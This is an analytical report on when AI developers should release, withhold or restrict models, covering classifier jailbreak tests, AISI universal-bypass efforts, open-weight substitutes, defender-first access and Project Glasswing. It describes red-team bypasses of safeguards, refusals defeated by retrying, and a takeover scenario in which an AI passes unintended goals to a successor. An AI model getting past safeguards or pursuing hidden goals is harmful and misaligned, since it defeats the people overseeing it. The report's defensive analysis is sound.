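The developer could also block biology, the subject that carries the catastrophic risk, and release the rest. If biology provided 2 of the 10 units of benefit and blocking it cut the chance of catastrophe by nine-tenths, the monthly gain would be 7.2 − 1.2 − 1, or 5. With these numbers, releasing the model with biology blocked is better than releasing all of it or waiting. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it launched Fable 5, in effect using a safety margin to withhold one capability while releasing others, though it did not publish such a calculation.

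The case for wide access is stronger in cybersecurity. Defenders can use a model to find and fix the flaws attackers would exploit, and people can usually recover from an attack on one company's computers. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI argued that broad access would help defenders because its tests suggested the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It added that this opportunity might shrink as models became more capable of attacks.

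Later tests suggest that those capabilities have improved quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and told models to take control of its research systems, with the models' safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The network had no human defenders, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the results do not show that these models could reliably break into a well-defended company.

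Cyberattacks can also be catastrophic, for instance if they disable a power grid. Cybersecurity and biology may call for different release decisions because the likely harms and the benefits to defenders differ, but a developer still has to consider the worst cases in both.

### Tests of constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its classifiers. In the first, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offering up to $15,000 for a universal bypass. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying, and nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be suitable for ordinary use.

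Sharma and colleagues tested their first system against determined people, then built a more practical version and tested it automatically. With its new classifiers, the later version refused over 95% of bypass attempts, compared with 14% when the model had only its trained refusals. These classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing required by 23.7%.

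By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had found weaknesses in that design and tested three successors. They counted a bypass as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | Testers' attempts | High-risk bypasses | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
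|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks of request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the drop in computing power required. The last system used about a fortieth as much as the second, which makes it practical to check every conversation.

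The evidence that the later design is also harder to bypass is weaker, because testers found so few bypasses. At the earlier design's rate, they would have been expected to find between three and four in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between tests, and the systems guarded different models.

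None of these results measures d. Paid testers attempting a fixed set of questions are not a representative sample of misusers, and refusing an attempt doesn't necessarily prevent harm. The 95% refusal rate shows that classifiers helped a great deal against the kinds of bypass tested, but it would be a mistake to put 0.95 into the formula.

### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal bypass. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says they found one for every system they tested, but the effort varied widely. For two models released six months apart, finding a bypass for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one and more than seven hours on the other. The experts used a publicly known weakness on the first model but needed a new technique for the second. AISI expected a novice to need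 far longer.

Seven hours of expert work is probably enough to deter most opportunistic misusers, but it is little work for a criminal group or a government. Biological misuse is also among the best-defended areas, and AISI often found bypasses much more easily elsewhere. AISI suggests that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend, since a developer can block more without hindering legitimate users. In cybersecurity, AISI took six hours to develop a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 and could not verify OpenAI's final fix, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

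A bypass can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two bypass methods to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. Someone who bypasses the safeguards to misuse the model may therefore get worse help than a legitimate user, though some bypasses seem to reduce accuracy much less than others.

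A long search that finds no bypass is encouraging, but the result depends on who searches. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that an outside bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses, had found no universal bypass in more than 1,000 hours of work. It also acknowledged that AISI had made early progress towards one, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty program found a universal bypass for the third system in the table above either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

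Automation could make such searches cheaper for both attackers and defenders. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours (time on specialised AI chips) to look for universal bypasses of GPT-5.6 so that it could fix them. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems.

### What waiting for full safeguards can mean

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully resistant to bypasses, and that it expected someone to find universal bypasses eventually. Anthropic had a reason to say this because it was defending its own release, but AISI bypassed the safeguards on every system it tested, which independently supports the claim.

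Waiting for safeguards that nobody can bypass would therefore probably mean never releasing the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might define and test a more workable standard. The developer sets a limit on expected large-scale harm. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and testers record how many they can get the model to fulfil as they spend more time on bypasses. The developer adjusts the results for other safeguards, such as account bans, and uses them to estimate whether expected harm is below the limit.

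The estimate still depends on how many people would attempt misuse, how hard they would try and what they would do with the answers. Testing a model cannot establish any of these. Shah and colleagues recommend giving testers extra advantages to allow for attackers who try harder than the testers do. They also want testers to work separately from the people who build the safeguards, because the two groups might otherwise share blind spots.

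Waiting is worthwhile while release is expected to do more harm than good each month, even though no safeguard will be perfect. Once the expected effect is positive, delay loses that benefit, and a developer that can improve its safeguards equally fast after release has little reason to wait. Partial safeguards can also give others more time. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can delay cheap, widespread misuse while society prepares for it.

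Delay improves safeguards only if the developer uses the time to work on them. AISI found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. Safeguard strength depended mostly on how much work the developer had put in. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5 by moving staff from other teams.

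## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

Withholding a model prevents misuse only by people who have no *substitute*, meaning another model or tool that is about as useful for their task. If a criminal group has a substitute and a hospital's security team doesn't, withholding the model barely hinders the criminals but deprives the hospital of a chance to defend itself. Whether withholding makes people safer therefore depends on which groups have substitutes and how soon the others will find them.

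### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds to what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that judging an open model's risk requires comparing the model with its substitutes. Suppose a gang could break into 40 companies a year with the tools it already has and 50 with a new model. The marginal risk from this gang is ten break-ins a year. Benefits can be calculated the same way. If defenders could prevent 30 break-ins with existing tools and 45 with the new model, the marginal benefit is 15 more break-ins prevented.

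Marginal risk can mislead when many developers rely on it. If each developer compares its model only with those already public, every release can look nearly harmless and then become the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each add five break-ins a year together add 50, so somebody also has to track the total.

### How quickly each group finds a substitute

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* presents a mathematical model of a laboratory that has already built an AI system useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory restricts access, sophisticated misusers can look for substitutes. They might steal a model's weights, buy access through intermediaries, or train a copy on another model's answers (distillation). Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, often lack those options and may have to wait for somebody to publish a comparable model.

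Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment. S is the yearly rate at which sophisticated misusers find one, and D is the rate for defenders. The average wait in years is one divided by the rate. In the paper's baseline, S is 0.95 and D is 0.70, so misusers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

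To compare how long each group has the capability, Commey gives later years less weight than earlier ones. With a discount rate of ρ, a group's expected discounted time with a substitute is

rate / (ρ × (rate + ρ)).

The paper sets the discount rate ρ at 0.35, which makes permanent access starting today worth 2.86 discounted years. Under restriction, misusers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90. A group's discounted access always increases with the rate at which it finds substitutes, so restriction gives misusers more than defenders exactly when the misusers' rate, S, exceeds the defenders' rate, D. These figures are averages, so a particular defender may still find a substitute before a particular misuser does.

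A developer may also want to know how much difference releasing the model now would make by a certain date. The chance that an actor would still have no substitute after t years is e^(−rate × t), where e is about 2.718. Immediate release gives the actor the capability anyway, so on average it adds

q × e^(−rate × t),

where q is how useful the model is to that actor. The table applies this to the baseline and to two counterexamples from the paper, after one year.

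| Case | S | D | q for misusers | q for defenders | Added to misusers | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.425 | 0.472 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.223 |
| Model much more useful for attack | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.677 | 0.607 |

In the second case, about 82% of misusers would still lack a substitute after a year, compared with 22% of defenders, so release would add about 3.7 times as much capability to misusers as to defenders. In the third, misusers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds more to misusers because the model is five times as useful for attack as for defense. Knowing who finds substitutes faster is not enough to decide whether to release a model.

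Opportunistic misusers rarely look for a substitute, so the rate at which they find one may be close to zero. If so, release adds almost the full value of q for them, however long the developer would otherwise have waited.

### When broad release beats controlled access

Commey compares open-weight release with *controlled access*, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers or admits only approved users. Controlled access is less strict than withholding as defined here, since some outsiders can use the model, but most defenders still cannot.

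In a simplified version of the model, harm rises in proportion to the capability misusers have. Let H be the total discounted harm that sophisticated misusers would do if they had the model from today. Under controlled access, a share S/(S + ρ) of that harm happens anyway, because they find substitutes. Let G be what society would gain from broad release, compared with controlled access, if they could never find one. G is often negative. The gain from broad release is then

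G + H × S/(S + ρ).

The faster misusers find substitutes, the less harm controlled access prevents, so the gain from broad release rises with S. If θ stands for −G/H, broad release becomes better once S passes a threshold of

ρ × θ/(1 − θ).

The next table shows how this works with an invented H of 10 and the paper's discount rate of 0.35.

| G | θ | Threshold for S | Average wait for a substitute at the threshold |
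|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.6 | 0.53 a year | 23 months |
| −8 | 0.8 | 1.4 a year | 9 months |
| −12 | 1.2 | None: controlled access is always better | – |
| +1 | −0.1 | None: broad release is always better | – |

In the first row, broad release is better if sophisticated misusers would otherwise find a substitute in less than 23 months on average. In the third row, controlled access is better even if they already have a substitute, because broad release does so much other damage. This can happen when opportunistic misuse is severe or when release risks a large, irreversible loss. In the last row, the benefits of wide access are large enough to justify release even if sophisticated misusers would never have found a substitute.

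The threshold also depends on what additional defenders contribute. Independent maintainers know software, languages and local systems that a few selected companies may never examine. If their work prevents more harm than those companies could, G rises and the threshold falls. However, new users add protection only if they use the model, and Commey notes that there still needs to be evidence for the claim that open models improve security.

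### Comparing four release policies

The full version of Commey's model assumes that harm grows faster as misusers get further ahead of defenders. It compares controlled access with three kinds of open-weight release: publishing the weights at once with default safeguards, doing so with minimal restrictions, or giving selected defenders the AI model before publishing the safeguarded weights. In the baseline, default safeguards stop 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the AI model's value to defenders by 13%. Sophisticated misusers can remove these safeguards completely.

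Commey calculated each policy's welfare, meaning its benefits minus its harms. He then repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of input values spread across chosen ranges. The 13 inputs included S, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the harm from irreversible losses.

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of the 2,048 points where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then safeguarded open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
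| Safeguarded open weights at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

All four totals are negative partly because the model counts some harm that would occur under any policy, so only the differences between them matter. The defender-first policy does best in the baseline, with a head start of 1.72 years. But Commey limited the head start to two years at most, and he warns against treating its length as a recommendation.

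Commey used illustrative inputs rather than estimates from data. The 43.6% figure is therefore the share of the points he chose to test at which safeguarded open weights won, not the probability that they are the best policy. Controlled access won at only 7.7% of points when he narrowed the ranges, but at 32.3% when he widened them, almost as many as safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The share for minimally restricted weights rose from 0.5% with the narrow ranges to 10.6% with the wide ones.

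The results are more useful for showing which inputs a developer should try to measure. Controlled access came out ahead at 25.3% of points in the quarter of the range where sophisticated misusers found substitutes most slowly, and at 12.9% in the quarter where they found them fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse made a bigger difference, with controlled access ahead at 2.5% of points in the lowest quarter of that range and 38.2% in the highest. The assumed benefits of wider access also had a larger effect than the speed of substitution. A developer that studies only how quickly a foreign intelligence agency could copy its model might therefore make the wrong choice.

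Commey's comparison of four policies also omits general hosted release, an option that matters a great deal in practice. A hosted release like that of Fable 5 gives many more people access than his controlled option does, without the permanent loss of control that comes with open weights. A developer therefore cannot use his results to decide whether to release a hosted model with partial safeguards or to wait.

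### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open-weight models are the best-measured substitutes. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In cybersecurity, the gap seems to be a little longer. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers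 the longer test weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. It judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened since July.

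Results differ widely between tasks, which these averages do not show. Semgrep, a software security company, tested how well models find a common flaw that lets users open records they should not see. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure of accuracy, slightly above the best Claude model tested. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said no open-weight model was close to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits.

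The two government institutes reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model, in July. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they tested it on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never produced an exploit that could run arbitrary code, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. It did better in AISI's simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts. For someone attacking a small, poorly defended company, K3 may already be an adequate substitute, though it would be a poor one for someone trying to break into Chrome.

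Open-weight models have since become better at writing exploits. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had written exploits for flaws in six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users, which is easier than discovering the flaws itself.

In November, the evaluation company Vals compared a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, with an open-weight DeepSeek model in two simulated company networks. The OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report that draws on WIRED. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model,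 so an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model.

Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap if the companies hosting the open models run them badly.

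### What the lag means for withholding

The lag compares the release dates of models with similar scores, so it doesn't measure S directly. A government might steal a model months before anyone publishes an equivalent, and a small criminal group might take months to use a published one effectively.

The lag suggests how long withholding can help. If an open-weight equivalent will appear in exactly six months, withholding a model for three months delays people who would use either one by three months, but withholding it for a year delays them by only six months. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others have the same capability without the safeguards. That is a reason for a short delay if defenders use the time well, but it does little to support a long one.

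Withholding may lengthen the lag too, since rivals cannot distil a model without seeing its answers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists distillation as one route to a substitute, but calculates the threshold as if misusers find substitutes at a fixed rate. If complete withholding lowers that rate, the calculation may underestimate how long it delays them.

An open-weight release reaches misusers and defenders on the same day. Commey's model does not represent such shared events because it assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently. When both groups can download the same weights, the one that can use them sooner has the advantage. In a separate test, he added delays between the publication of weights and their effective use. In that test, publishing safeguarded weights immediately did better than giving selected defenders a head start only if defenders could use the weights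 effectively sooner than sophisticated misusers could.

A lack of hardware can delay defenders even after a model's weights are published. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July but recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips. A small hospital is unlikely to have them, although it may be able to pay another company to host the model. Laws can also delay defenders. In July, a writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face could not have used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems. Criminals would be less likely than defenders to obey such a ban.

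The supply of substitutes depends on other developers' release decisions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that Z.ai wanted time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. If several developers delayed their releases together, people who want to misuse a model would have fewer substitutes, and each delay would achieve more. If one developer withholds a model alone, the effect depends on rivals that may have good commercial reasons to publish theirs.

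Governments have limited influence over the spread of AI models. Commey notes that US controls on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. China's rules for public AI services do not let it recall copies held abroad.

### The gap between internal and public models

A company that withholds a model from the public may still be using it internally. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It was written four months after Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally, when the model was still not public.

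The post's main concern is that an AI system, or a few people controlling one, could take over the world. A company might use its best model to automate AI research and build the next model. If the first model has goals that nobody intended, it could pass them on to its successor. By the time the company considers a public release, the successor may be too capable and too useful for anyone to stop. In *AI 2027*, the post's example scenario, an AI builds a successor with the wrong goals in late 2027, company and government leaders defer to the successor by December, and the catastrophe comes in 2030. A safety test just before public release would do little to prevent this, since the dangerous step happened earlier and in private.

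Delaying public release can make this worse by widening the gap between the models the company has and the ones everyone else knows about. Legislators and outside researchers would work with older models and might not see the danger in time, while the few people with access to the newest model gained more power. Giving selected partners access would help somewhat, but according to the post, it would probably miss most of the benefits of a public release.

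The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports one part of this argument, because a model withheld from the public still harmed outsiders. According to Commey's summary, OpenAI's investigation found that the main cause was a research model available only inside the company, which OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. However, OpenAI's failure was in containing a model during testing, so the attack is weak evidence for earlier public release.

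AI Futures Notes concedes that delaying public release reduces misuse in the near term. It considers the effect unclear in the medium term and probably bad in the long term, because society would have less practice dealing with capable models and could face larger jumps when they arrived. It favours public release overall for most people's values, except for someone concerned only with human misuse over the next weeks or months. It says plausibly the biggest downside of public release is that it helps other companies do AI research faster.

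The post accepts a delay to prevent near-term misuse, and that is the kind of misuse a developer faces when deciding how to protect hospitals from criminals this year. The post's argument is stronger against a policy of withholding every new model for many months while using it to build the next one. The argument also depends on how much one worries about an AI takeover, and the post calls its recommendation tentative.

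### When withholding is worth the delay

The case for withholding a model is strongest when there are many opportunistic misusers. Those without a substitute must wait as long as the model is withheld, even if every intelligence agency already has an equivalent.

Suppose a unit of capability gives defenders a benefit of 10 and lets sophisticated misusers do harm of 6. With the baseline figures in the first table, release would give defenders a benefit of about 4.7 after a year and add about 2.6 of harm from sophisticated misusers. Release is then better than withholding by a little over 1 if opportunistic misusers would do harm of 1, but worse by a little under 1 if they would do harm of 3, with the other figures unchanged.

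Opportunistic misusers may soon have substitutes for a withheld model. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals just by trying again a few times. An attempt at the simulated company network cost an estimated $1.19 with that model, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop the institutes from using it to develop exploits. A developer should therefore not assume that the rate for opportunistic misusers is zero, at least for cyberattacks that open-weight models can already carry out.

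There is much less evidence about substitutes in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results, and a general index such as Epoch's does not measure how much an open model would help someone make a pathogen. If no adequate substitute exists, withholding the dangerous capability could delay sophisticated misusers as well as opportunistic ones.

The risk of irreversible loss is another reason to wait, especially before publishing weights. Suppose sophisticated misusers already have a substitute, and publishing the weights would bring a net benefit of 1 unit a year after subtracting the harm from added opportunistic misuse. At the paper's discount rate of 0.35, that net benefit is worth 1/0.35, or about 2.9 units in total. Publishing is better only if the expected irreversible loss is smaller than 2.9 units. A hosted release may meet this condition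 more easily, because the developer can end access if the harm is greater than expected.

Defenders may also be slower than misusers to benefit from a release. In The Next Web's article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, the director of the safety organisation SaferAI, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities as open weights. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues in the same article that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Both could be right about different organisations, since a software company can install a fix for all its customers at once, while a hospital may depend on equipment it cannot easily update.

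Developers have commercial reasons to misjudge these questions. A company that sells access to a closed model may exaggerate the security benefits of keeping it closed, because it earns the revenue while excluded defenders suffer the harm. Companies that gain customers from an open model may understate the misuse because it harms other people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends that a developer state in writing which groups a restriction would delay, for how long, and what protection defenders could put in place in that time. The developer should then review the decision if a comparable foreign model appears, if running such models becomes much cheaper, or if the promised protection does not arrive.

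## Giving defenders access first

A developer that withholds a model delays people who would use it for protection as well as people who would misuse it. It can spare selected defenders some of that delay by giving them the model before anyone else. The period between their access and public release is a *defender-first window*. Developers have tried this mainly in cybersecurity, so nearly all the evidence comes from that field.

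### Why attackers often finish first

Suppose a popular web server contains a flaw that nobody has noticed. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of it. One exploit that works on one unpatched machine may be enough. The maintainers have to find the same flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait for thousands of organisations to install it.

Those organisations have good reasons to be slow. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that a bad patch can break working systems, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports in 2024. Software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw, according to figures in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

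Security researchers give software makers a head start through *coordinated disclosure*. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and usually waits 90 days before publishing it. This protects people only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime and users install the patch before attackers use it to work out the flaw, which they can often do by comparing the old and new versions of the program. *The Oracle's Gambit* argues that AI has weakened both conditions. Several people can now find the same flaw cheaply and independently, and attackers can turn a patch into an exploit in hours instead of days or weeks. Giving defenders a better model first is a way to restore the head start.

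### A game between a developer, a defender and an attacker

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues model early access for defenders as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and decides for how many weeks only the defender will have the new model. Zero weeks means an immediate public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both the defender and the attacker, which leaves them with the previous one.

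The defender and the attacker then compete for 48 weekly rounds over up to three flaws. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw, and its AI model determines the chance of success. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The patch then reaches another ninth of the machines each week. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. With a working exploit, the attacker can strike every week, and the damage is proportional to the share of machines still unpatched.

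Nobody has measured the weekly chances of success, so Landolt and colleagues asked a panel of language models to estimate them from benchmark results. These are the estimates for three of the five models they studied.

| Step | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw (either side) | 7% | 22% | 31% |
| Writing an exploit | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Working backwards from a patch | 6% | 17% | 29% |
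| Writing a patch | 9% | 24% | 31% |
| Testing a patch | 12% | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 31% chance of success each week takes an average of 1/0.31, or 3.2, weeks. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch, and installation takes nine more. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks, so on average the patch ships first.

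The results below are from the full game. Defender welfare is the total damage plus a small penalty for each of the defender's actions, written as a negative number, so a figure closer to zero is better.

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Defender welfare | Attack frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | −13.79 | 0.27 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | −13.22 | 0.34 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | −9.47 | 0.26 |

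Giving both sides a much better model increases attacks by about a quarter and hardly helps the defender. A better model speeds up finding flaws and writing patches, but patches still take nine weeks to reach machines, so an attacker who is ready earlier has more weeks to do damage. Keeping the attacker one model behind improves the defender's welfare by 3.75.

In the last row, the attacker never gets the new model. A developer that plans an eventual public release has to choose when, and it loses something with each week of delay. When there are two flaws, the best early-access window lasts 24 rounds, or 168 days. Compared with an immediate public release, it improves welfare by 3.48 and cuts attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27, which is most of what a permanent gap would achieve.

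This result depends heavily on the estimated chances of success. By the same averages, if both sides had GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker would have an exploit after 39. With newer models the attacker finishes first, because the panel thought that exploit writing had improved more than sixfold since GPT-4o and patch writing only about threefold. A model that improved patching more than attack might be safe to give to both sides at once.

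The panel is also a weak source for these numbers because it consisted of five expert personas, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all played by GPT-5.1. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates by as much as the personas disagreed, a defender-first window was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. But personas played by the same model may share its mistakes, so their disagreement may understate the uncertainty.

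The length of the window is even less certain. It is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks (168 days) with two, while real defenders face thousands of flaws. How much the developer loses by delaying is also an assumption. The game supports giving defenders a head start, but the 168-day window is not a recommendation for any real release.

### The chance that protection arrives in time

The game assumes that the attacker stays one model behind until the window closes. A real attacker might steal the model or download a rival's. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* has a formula for the chance that a defender turns early access into working protection before a sophisticated misuser finds a substitute and before the public release. Let u be the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection, S the yearly rate at which sophisticated misusers find a substitute, and T the length of the window in years.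 The chance is

u/(u + S) × (1 − e^(−(u + S)T)).

The fraction u/(u + S) is the chance that the defender would finish before the misuser if both had unlimited time. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

The table applies the formula to slow and fast defenders and misusers.

| Average time to deploy protection | Average time to find a substitute | 168-day window | One-year window | Unlimited window |
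|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (u = 2.5) | 13 months (S = 0.95) | 58% | 70% | 72% |
| 5 months (u = 2.5) | 3 months (S = 4) | 37% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 years (u = 0.5) | 13 months (S = 0.95) | 17% | 26% | 34% |
| 2 years (u = 0.5) | 3 months (S = 4) | 10% | 11% | 11% |

The top row uses the paper's baseline rates, which are illustrative. The bottom row uses its example of a nearly useless window, in which a defender with a year of exclusive access has only an 11% chance of being protected in time. Extending that window forever would not help, because the misuser almost always finds a substitute first.

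Helping defenders work faster can be more useful than giving them more time. In the third row, doubling the one-year window to two years raises the chance from 26% to 33%. Halving the average time to deploy protection instead raises it to 44%.

Under the formula, the protection from the 168-day window (about five and a half months) also depends heavily on how quickly misusers find a substitute. At the baseline rate, a sophisticated misuser has a 65% chance of still lacking one when the window closes, but if substitutes take three months on average, the chance is only 16%. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, so an attacker might catch up at about the time the window ends.

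Early access can still be useful when its chance of success is low. The formula counts protection that arrives a week after the misuser catches up as a failure, even though it would prevent every later attack. But the formula also overstates the benefit of early access, because it counts any deployed patch as effective and leaves out the risk that a chosen defender leaks the model.

### Project Glasswing

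Anthropic began the best-documented period of early access for defenders on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would give Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally, to the Linux Foundation and to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

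The partners found flaws quickly. A 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. This comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, because Mozilla examined a different version and may have searched harder.

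Fixing the flaws was slower. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The table shows how many high- or critical-severity flaws had reached each stage by 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked the finding | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
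| People agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

The maintainers had patched only 14% of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic had reported some of these without checking them, because the maintainers preferred that. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Anthropic also noted that it was still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period, and that it was probably missing some patches that maintainers had not announced.

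The update reports that in the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for business customers, people used it with the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. That total isn't limited to serious flaws, so it isn't directly comparable with the 75. But Anthropic attributed the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. More staff might therefore have helped many defenders more than a better model.

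In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic publicity move and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches, and he objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release the details.

Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to totals. The May update gives no overall figure for how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had patches, which an outsider would need to judge whether the window was working. Schneier's claim about the model's ability is harder to assess, and he offered no evidence for it. Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise, though Anthropic agreed that many public models could already find large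 numbers of flaws.

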